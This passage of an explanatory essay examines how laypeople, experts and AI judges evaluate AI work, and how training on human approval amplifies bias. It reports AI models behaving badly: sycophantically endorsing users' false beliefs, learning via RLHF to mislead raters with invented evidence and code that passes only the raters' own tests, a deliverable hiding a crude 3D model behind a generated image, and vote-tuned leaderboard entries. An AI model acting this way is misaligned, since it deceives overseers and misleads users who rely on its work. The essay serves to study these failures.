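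The same uncertainty affects *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), in which a human expert's advice on a consumer complaint scored lower on average than every AI model's. The paper suggests that the expert put empathy and practical relevance ahead of detail. If raters reward detail, an AI can score higher by including more of it, even when the client doesn't need it.

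In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) paired professional fact-checks of false COVID-19 claims with versions by older AI models, matching the texts for length to remove one surface cue. Ninety-nine laypeople who didn't know AI was involved compared five pairs each. About 62% of responses favored the AI's article on each of clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Readers praised its structure, neutral tone and professional appearance.

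The AI's articles won even though they scored lower than the professional ones on certainty and use of evidence in a software analysis of style. So surface cues other than confidence, such as tidy, neutral writing, can persuade people. But matching for length may have put the professionals at a disadvantage, because their articles averaged 765 words and the experiment used only those between 250 and 400, which may not have been their best work. Readers who hadn't studied the claim also couldn't judge which article was complete, because they didn't know what should be there.

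### Sympathy and agreement

A reply that comforts someone seeking emotional support can also confirm a one-sided story. Suppose a user writes that a friend hasn't answered her message because the friend despises her. The reply can soothe her, suggest another explanation, or agree that the friend despises her. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call these behaviors Soothe, Reframe and Endorse, and tested whether laypeople notice Endorse.

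GPT-5.6 answered each of about 3,000 Reddit posts three times, with no role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models then scored the nearly 9,000 answers. Both roles made the answers more soothing. Compared with having no role, GPT-5.6 endorsed the user's view of events more often as a friend, but less often as a therapist, when it also offered more alternative explanations.

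In the human part of the study, 94 American adults each read one post and its three answers, without knowing that an AI had written them. They rated how helpful each answer was and marked which of nine specific things it did, three of which were forms of endorsement. Two clinically trained experts independently coded 60 of the 90 answers. In the 30 cases where both experts saw endorsement, a majority of the laypeople also saw it in 18 (60%). When both experts saw no endorsement, the laypeople agreed 86% of the time (specificity).

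| Behavior | Laypeople caught it when present | Laypeople were right when it was absent | Agreement between the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

The last column is a kappa score, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The table suggests that laypeople missed 40% of the endorsements because they were more reluctant to report endorsement than the other two behaviors. The two percentages in each row add up to 100 for a judge who marks answers at random, and to 145, 147 and 146 for the laypeople. By this measure, laypeople could tell endorsement from its absence about as well as they could the other two behaviors. A developer might catch more endorsements by acting whenever a single layperson reports one, but would also get more false alarms.

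Chi and colleagues conclude that endorsement is particularly hard for laypeople to see. Their other evidence is that individual laypeople hardly agreed with one another about it, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.29 for soothing. But the experts had trouble too, agreeing only moderately (0.40), and with so few answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. With only thirty cases, the laypeople's true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

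The laypeople found the three versions about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the version with no role 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it seems, because the versions didn't differ much. The form of endorsement that most separated the friend from the therapist was 13 percentage points more common in the friend's answers, so in many sets of answers the raters had no difference in endorsement to reward or penalize. Comparing the ratings of individual answers with and without endorsement would be a better test.

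It also isn't clear that the raters should have marked endorsement down. Chi and colleagues note that agreement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly, and they didn't measure how users felt or acted afterwards. The study does establish that a developer who collects only helpfulness ratings wouldn't learn how often the model endorses users' accounts.

### Near-experts and deep experts

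Hiring experts is the natural remedy for what laypeople miss, but experts vary in how well they know the exact topic. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, using systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Their annotators were four computer scientists and a mathematician. In the main part of the study, annotators spent 45 to 50 minutes reading and ranking three reports on the same question. Two annotators gave the same verdict on a pair of reports (first better, second better, or tie) just 55% of the time. They agreed more when the systems differed clearly in quality, much as listeners found it easier to pick the winning pianist when the rival was much weaker.

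Two smaller tests varied the annotators' expertise. In one, the four computer scientists served as near-experts, judging reports on 20 questions they had picked from a list as closest to their own fields. In the other, all five annotators served as deep experts, judging reports on 25 questions they had written themselves on topics they knew intimately. The published figures show how often the annotators agreed with an AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored the same reports. Neither test measured the annotators' accuracy.

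| What the annotator and the AI judge compared | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Rank correlation, near-experts | Rank correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's overall preference and AI's overall score | 65.0% | 57.3% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average of the four scores below | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Relevance: does each passage address the question? | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
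| Coverage: are the necessary points there? | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citation precision: do the cited sources support the claims? | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Citation recall: does every claim have support? | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |

With deeper expertise, percentage agreement rose by 11 points on relevance and hardly changed on coverage and citation precision. It fell by 10 points on citation recall and by about 8 on both overall measures. The rank correlation fell on every measure, including relevance.

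Hwang and colleagues infer that the AI judge's ratings are more like a general researcher's than a specialist's. If they are right, a developer who validates an AI judge against ordinary experts will overestimate how well it agrees with the people who know the topic best. But the evidence is thin. The near-experts made 60 pairwise comparisons and the deep experts 75, so the difference between the two groups' percentages has a standard error of about nine points, and none of the differences is clearly more than chance. The two tests also used different questions and one different system, and the mathematician took part only in the second.

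### Differences of taste and missed errors

When two raters disagree, they may want different things or one may have missed something, and a record of their choices doesn't show which. The difference matters because a developer can reasonably give people with different tastes different answers, but an answer with an error is wrong even for the rater who missed it.

To show annotators what they may have missed, Hwang and colleagues gave them the AI judge's reasons on passages where the two had disagreed. The annotators could keep their verdict, switch to the AI's, or call the AI's view a reasonable alternative. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own verdict about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, near-experts were more likely to switch, and deep experts were more likely to call the AI's view a reasonable alternative.

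A rater may switch because she trusts the AI more than herself, rather than because she has found a mistake. The method works best when the reason points to something she can check. If the contract rater switches to analysis B after seeing that clause 22 suspends clause 14, her first choice was an error by her own standards. If she understands the clause and still prefers A because her boss likes headings, her preference is a matter of taste.

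The same reader can prefer simple poems and misunderstand difficult ones. Enjoying a simple poem more than one by T. S. Eliot isn't a mistake, but thinking that a difficult poem makes no sense, when it does, is one. Porter and Machery suggest that some readers made this mistake with the human poems, taking their complexity for incoherence.

Experts' own disagreements are hard to sort in this way. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. A small language model given no information about the individual experts matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's only 2%. After the researchers had edited information about each expert's background into the model, adding the experts' stated criteria made it match seven of the nine less well. They conclude that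 experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that disagreement among them can reflect genuine differences in judgment.

That may be true of how innovative a proposal is. But the experts also scored market size, and two very different estimates of the same market can't both be right. The failed edits are also weak evidence about what experts know, because the editing technique was designed mainly to change facts and may not be able to add a way of judging.

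Wording can affect experts' judgment of work whose substance hasn't changed. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 polish passages from published papers, and 20 experts in the field rated the polished versions as clearer and more exciting. It is reasonable to prefer clearer writing, but the higher excitement ratings are more worrying because the research was the same. A reviewer who finds a result more exciting after a language model has rewritten it may also think it more important.

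Raters can help to separate the two if they answer factual questions before giving a preference. The crowd workers who rated gallbladder operations saw the missing safety step because the researchers asked about it. Researchers could similarly ask raters whether an AI's medical answer names a cause before asking whether they like it. This helps only with faults that the researchers anticipate.

### The Remote Labor Index

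Some tests of complex work have trained graders compare an AI's work with a finished professional example. The best-known, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did. Three graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate, the share of projects that pass, of 2.5%.

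Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They switched to overall judgments and trained the graders with videos and written guidance on common AI faults. If the professional's work had small flaws, graders had to forgive the same flaws in the AI's. The researchers revised the instructions until graders agreed on at least 85% of a sample, and agreement reached 94.4% with the final version.

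That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each grader passed a share p of the projects at random, two graders would agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 95% when p is 2.5%. Nearly all of the AI work failed, often for reasons that anyone could see. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Graders needed only 11 minutes per project on average. When they compared two AI deliverables with each other, which is harder, they agreed 57% of the time, with a chance level of 33%.

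The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the scores were right. They reviewed every deliverable that graders had passed, which guards against false approval. Two of them also re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no acceptable work that graders had rejected. But finding none in 50 is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score.

AI agents have since improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the first results. Two graders who each passed 15.8% of projects at random would agree 73% of the time, but if the rate rose to 40%, they would agree only 52% of the time. High agreement is therefore less likely to be due to chance as scores rise, but grading also gets harder. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement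 to fall as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. Reviewing every pass also takes more work, since a score of 15.8% means about 38 projects, compared with six at 2.5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard run by the company that does the grading, already describes the process as slow and costly.

Better systems also make faults that are harder to find. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A grader who looked only at the picture would have approved it, because the deception could be discovered only by opening the 3D file.

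Replacing the human graders with an AI judge has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the files in real applications, and adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human graders had. At the same setting, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work (human graders passed 6.3%) and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's (human graders passed 8.3%). It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can therefore be useful for comparing systems but badly wrong about whether any of them is good enough, and a judge that is accurate on weak systems may pass too much work from stronger ones.

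Giving an AI judge the right answer doesn't always help. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis when it graded AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. It still gave much higher marks than the examining committee did for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, and it missed many of the weaknesses the committee found.

The human graders have a different problem because they know which deliverable is the professional's. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, that kind of knowledge shifted preferences about 15 points toward the human work. This bias probably had little effect when failures were obvious, but it could affect the result when the two deliverables are close in quality.

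The professional's work also stops being a useful standard once AI systems regularly match it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) discusses GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. By February 2026, the best model had won or tied 74% of the comparisons. A system that already wins most comparisons can improve a lot without its score rising much, and for some tasks the professional's work may leave little to improve.

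Brand and Burnham also point out that little is known about whether these experts judge as a paying customer would or respond to superficial features. Collecting more evaluations wouldn't settle this. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from experienced workers. Averaging that many evaluations evens out individual mistakes, but not any preference for polish that the workers share. An expert who prefers an AI's price quote to a professional's may have noticed better calculations or just a neater spreadsheet. To find out which, someone would have to check the calculations or see what happens when a company uses the quote.

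## What happens when AI systems are trained or ranked on human approval

An expert who prefers the neater of two price quotes affects one purchase. When a developer uses thousands of such preferences to train an AI system to write what experts choose, the same bias affects every quote the system writes afterwards.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose raters compare pairs of contract analyses that differ only in tone, and choose the more confident one 55% of the time. This does little harm in any one comparison, but a reward model trained on these choices will score every confident analysis slightly higher, whether or not it is right.

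The language model could also score higher by noticing that clause 22 suspends clause 14. But it would have to notice something different in each contract, and many raters would miss the point, whereas a confident tone raises the score on every contract. In the quality-and-polish model, one unit of polish raises a judge's score as much as two units of quality, so training will mostly add polish if polish is easier to add than quality.

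Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such a bias can grow. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In an idealized version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each possible answer according to its reward r:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

Here β measures how strongly the developer optimizes the model for reward. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer endorsement to correction in 55% of comparisons. That preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2. If the preference stays at 55% and nothing else affects the reward, the trained model will endorse the mistake 23% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 10 and 93% when β is 20.

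Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

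They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. On most questions the reward favored the truth, so considering more replies made the chosen one more likely to correct the user. Where the reward favored agreement, considering more replies made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since someone who holds a false belief may mistake agreement for accuracy. They didn't test this, but votes on Arena and thumbs-up clicks in chat products both come from the person who asked.

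### Answers that became harder to check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training misleads people as well as reward models. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

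For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one based on Arena votes and one on people's ratings of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they simulated a rater. Because their human raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In all three set-ups, people approved of the output more often after training, but it was hardly more often correct.

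| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each set-up. In the second set-up, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, although a coin flip between the two answers would have been wrong only 50% of the time. (Wen and colleagues counted an "unsure" verdict as a rejection.)

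The raters took as much care after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the errors were harder to find. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. Its programs were more tangled, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the model wrote an incorrect program both before and after training. The rater could see the mistake in the earlier version, which passed 58% of the full set of tests. The later version passed only 27% of them, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

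Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was right or the program passed all its tests. These models became more accurate, and false approval rose much less. The problem therefore came mainly from what the training rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning. But approval of these models rose only slightly or fell, so a developer who chose between models by approval would probably have picked a less accurate one.

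The time limits probably made the raters much easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had the same limits before and after the models' training, so the limits alone can't explain the rise in errors, but people given an hour might have caught many of them. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters, and one was based on Llama 2, from 2023. A current model would give fewer wrong answers to such questions, but we can't tell from this experiment whether its remaining mistakes would be easier or harder to spot.

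### Style without the knowledge

A model can acquire a persuasive style without being trained on approval. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the imitators had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy. These models are long out of date, but the reason crowd workers overrated them still applies, since a reader can see an answer's style without knowing whether its facts are right.

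*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. It proposed rating qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall score, which significantly improved AI judges' evaluations but not crowd workers'. Specific questions had helped the laypeople who rated gallbladder operations, probably because a short tutorial could teach them what to look for, but no tutorial can cover every fact that an answer might get wrong.

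### Voting leaderboards

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, can estimate the relative strength of two models that voters have never compared directly by using each model's results against the same other models. If voters prefer long answers, writing longer answers will raise a model's estimated strength.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove this part. They added a term for style to the formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

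$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here s is a model's strength, z measures how much the two answers differ in style, and γ is the weight voters give to that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Further terms cover headings, bold type and lists. Once all the weights are fitted to the votes, the strengths show how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

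When Li and colleagues applied this to the August 2024 rankings, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect.

This adjustment can also discount some real quality. Explaining the reasoning usually makes an answer longer, and may also make it better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that measuring the effect of length itself would require randomized trials. The method also adjusts only for the cues it measures. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

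### Models tuned for votes

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and publicized a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the version that ranked second was experimental. Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

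The experimental version fell only from second to fifth place when Arena adjusted for style. Either the tuning worked largely through features that the adjustment missed, or this version really was better at some of what voters wanted. Even that drop looks larger than it was, because many models had almost the same score. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

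In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Arena before the release. They argue that developers who can test many versions and publish only the best score have an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

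Luck accounts for part of the advantage of testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that this difference was within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that error until new votes correct it. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as more people vote. After the dispute, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

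New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters more. Arena says that private testing helps developers find their best models, which is true if voters can recognize the best model. Otherwise, private testing helps developers find the version that best suits voters' biases.

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data to test what a developer can gain from it. When Arena data rose from none to 70% of the training examples, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena users. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers are fitting their models to Arena rather than improving them.

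Arena pointed out that an AI judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The MMLU result is also weak evidence that the improvement was superficial, because training on users' questions could make a model more helpful with similar questions without teaching it more of the facts that MMLU tests.

### Crowds, trained annotators and the reward model's own bias

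How much style affects a set of ratings depends on who gave them and how. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using readers' votes to identify the preferred answer in each pair. They tested how well these reward models predicted other judges' choices, with and without information about the answers' length and formatting.

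That information made a substantial difference to predictions of Arena voters' choices and of GPT-4's, but hardly any for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators had training, written guidelines and colleagues who rated the same answers. Wang and colleagues call these annotators experts, but they weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions. Careful procedures may therefore reduce the influence of style even when raters have no special knowledge, although differences between the answers in each dataset could explain some of the contrast. A rater who is less swayed by length may still miss factual errors.

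Stack Exchange voters somewhat preferred longer answers, and the reward models initially exaggerated this bias. Early in training, one model predicted the vote correctly in 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, it improved on the second group without getting worse on the first. A developer with too little data or too small a reward model may therefore reward length more than the raters did, even before optimization amplifies the bias.

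### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, far more sycophantic. Lambert cites a user who told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably added to the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This early assessment, published within a week, gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

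Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, however, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks didn't test for. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

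The favorable user data were weaker evidence than they looked. They measured whether people liked the answers, which the new reward also encouraged, so they couldn't show whether people liked some answers for bad reasons. The testers were judging the behavior directly, so their doubts deserved more weight than they received. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they often do, blocking every release they doubt would also block many harmless updates.

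OpenAI now says it will test for sycophancy and will block a release over behavior problems even when user data look good. Its first explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs-up on a flattering answer long before finding out whether acting on it was wise.

### What approval gets right, and where answers can be checked

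Approval data have also made AI systems more useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, the largest reward model got steadily better at choosing correct answers in mathematics and programming as it trained on more Stack Exchange votes. Nobody had labeled the correct answers for it, so the votes must have contained information about accuracy.

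How often a reward model picked the correct answer of two depended partly on which website's votes it was trained on. With 800,000 pairs from each website, it was right 62% of the time after training on Stack Exchange, 59% after Reddit and 58% after Quora. Stack Exchange may have done best partly because people who vote on a programming answer have often just tried it.

Users also seem to benefit from more than style. In a draft paper on demand for language models, the economist El Hadi Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%.

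Developers no longer rely on approval alone. OpenAI says the things it rewards include correctness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Automatic checks don't reward a confident tone, but they catch only the faults they test for. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the programming reward also came from an automatic test, and the trained model learned to write programs that passed a few simple tests and failed others.

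Many other tasks, from giving legal advice to comforting someone, have no such check. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, which requires a reliable way to detect endorsement. That may be feasible for factual questions, but in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, even clinically trained experts agreed only moderately about which answers endorsed the user's view.

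Rewarding a model only for choosing the right answer also doesn't ensure that it explains the answer well. When Wen and colleagues trained their reading model this way, it was right more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and led raters to answer "unsure".

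## Whether people know when to defer to an AI that is better than they are

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, raters only had to decide whether an AI's answer was right. A doctor or analyst using an AI often has her own answer too, and when the two differ, she has to decide which to use. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she can match its accuracy by always accepting its answer. She can do better than the AI only if she overrides it mostly when it is wrong.

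### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI is right with probability p. The person overrides a share x of its right answers, replacing them with wrong ones, and corrects a share y of its wrong answers. Her accuracy is then

$$p(1-x) + (1-p)y$$

Overriding pays only if she corrects more answers than she spoils:

$$(1-p)y > px$$

The table shows what this requires of someone who corrects half of the AI's errors (y = 50%).

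| AI's accuracy | Right answers she can spoil before overriding stops paying | How much likelier she must be to override a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 75% | 16.7% | 3 times |
| 90% | 5.6% | 9 times |
| 99% | 0.5% | 99 times |

An AI that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. A reviewer who corrects 50 of those errors but changes 50 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones leaves the accuracy unchanged. If a new version is 99% accurate and she corrects and spoils answers at the same rates, she will correct five errors and spoil 55 right answers, which lowers the accuracy to 94%. Her review now does harm because she has fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. A company that found human review worthwhile with one model therefore can't assume that it will help with the next.

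Having her own answer helps a non-expert less than it might seem when she is deciding whether to defer to an AI. If the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, she is right on 70%, and their errors are independent, then only the AI is right on 27% of the questions and only she is right on 7%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 79% of the time, so she should defer unless she has a particular reason to trust herself on that question.

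A person would have reason to overrule the AI if she knew where it tends to fail. Suppose it analyzes 90% of contracts correctly overall, but only 40% of those in which a clause depends on a separate schedule. Out of 100 such contracts, it would get 40 right and 60 wrong. If she corrected half of the wrong answers, she would improve on the AI's accuracy as long as she spoiled fewer than 30 of the right ones.

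The formula also counts every mistake equally. In oversight, a reviewer who doubts an answer often sends it for another check instead of replacing it, so a false alarm wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong answer. With an AI that is 99% accurate, a reviewer who flags half of the errors and 10% of the right answers will raise 99 false alarms for every five errors she catches. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

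### What people and AI achieve together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The results are given as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

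One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly because it used the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy (73%) for each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, as one would expect from Kruger and Dunning's experiment with grammar tests. The bird result supports this. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73% to 90%, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones.

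The hotel review result is harder to interpret. Someone who overrode 9% of the AI's answers at random would score 69%. So would someone who corrected 39% of its wrong answers and changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, and that person can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. The meta-analysis is therefore only indirect evidence about whether people recognize when to defer, because it compares final scores and not which of the AI's answers people accepted.

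Part of the pattern may also come from the arithmetic of overriding rather than from differences in judgment. A person who corrects 30% of an AI's errors and spoils 10% of its right answers adds six points to the score of an AI that is 60% accurate, but takes six points from one that is 90% accurate. (For the first case to count as a gain in the meta-analysis, the combination would also have to beat the person's own score.)

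The results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and these showed an average loss (g = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference.

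These experiments predate current models, and most used AI that made predictions or classified things. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents had included 420 papers by October 2026. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

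The second figure looks worse than the one from 2024, but it doesn't establish that people use generative AI less well than they used older systems. It comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight outliers. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so its results lag behind the newest models.

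In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each worked on different parts of a task. Dividing the work in advance means people don't have to decide on every question whether to trust themselves or the AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of these experiments could explain the difference.

### Doctors, patients and test-takers

In a randomized trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

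The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from a source that did much better than they did. But failure to defer doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while a doctor who asked about only one symptom might not have received the answer that would have helped.

In an experiment released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues asked almost 1,300 people in the UK to read descriptions of medical problems and say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When language models were given the same descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.

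Some users left out details that the model needed. Others received a relevant condition from the model but didn't include it in their answer. This second group failed to recognize the relevant condition, since the model had mentioned several possibilities and a layperson had little basis for choosing among them.

People also misjudge how well they have done with an AI's help. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants solved about three more problems than a comparison population had, but overestimated their scores by about four. The improvement is less certain than the overestimate, because the comparison population wasn't a randomly assigned control group, whereas the overestimate compares participants' guesses with their own results. Participants who knew more about AI judged their scores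 less accurately. People who think they solved nearly every problem with the AI have little reason to change how they use it.

All three experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may ask for missing details more often, which would help when a user's question is incomplete. The user would still have to decide what to do when she disagrees with the model's answer.

### Before and after people see a mistake

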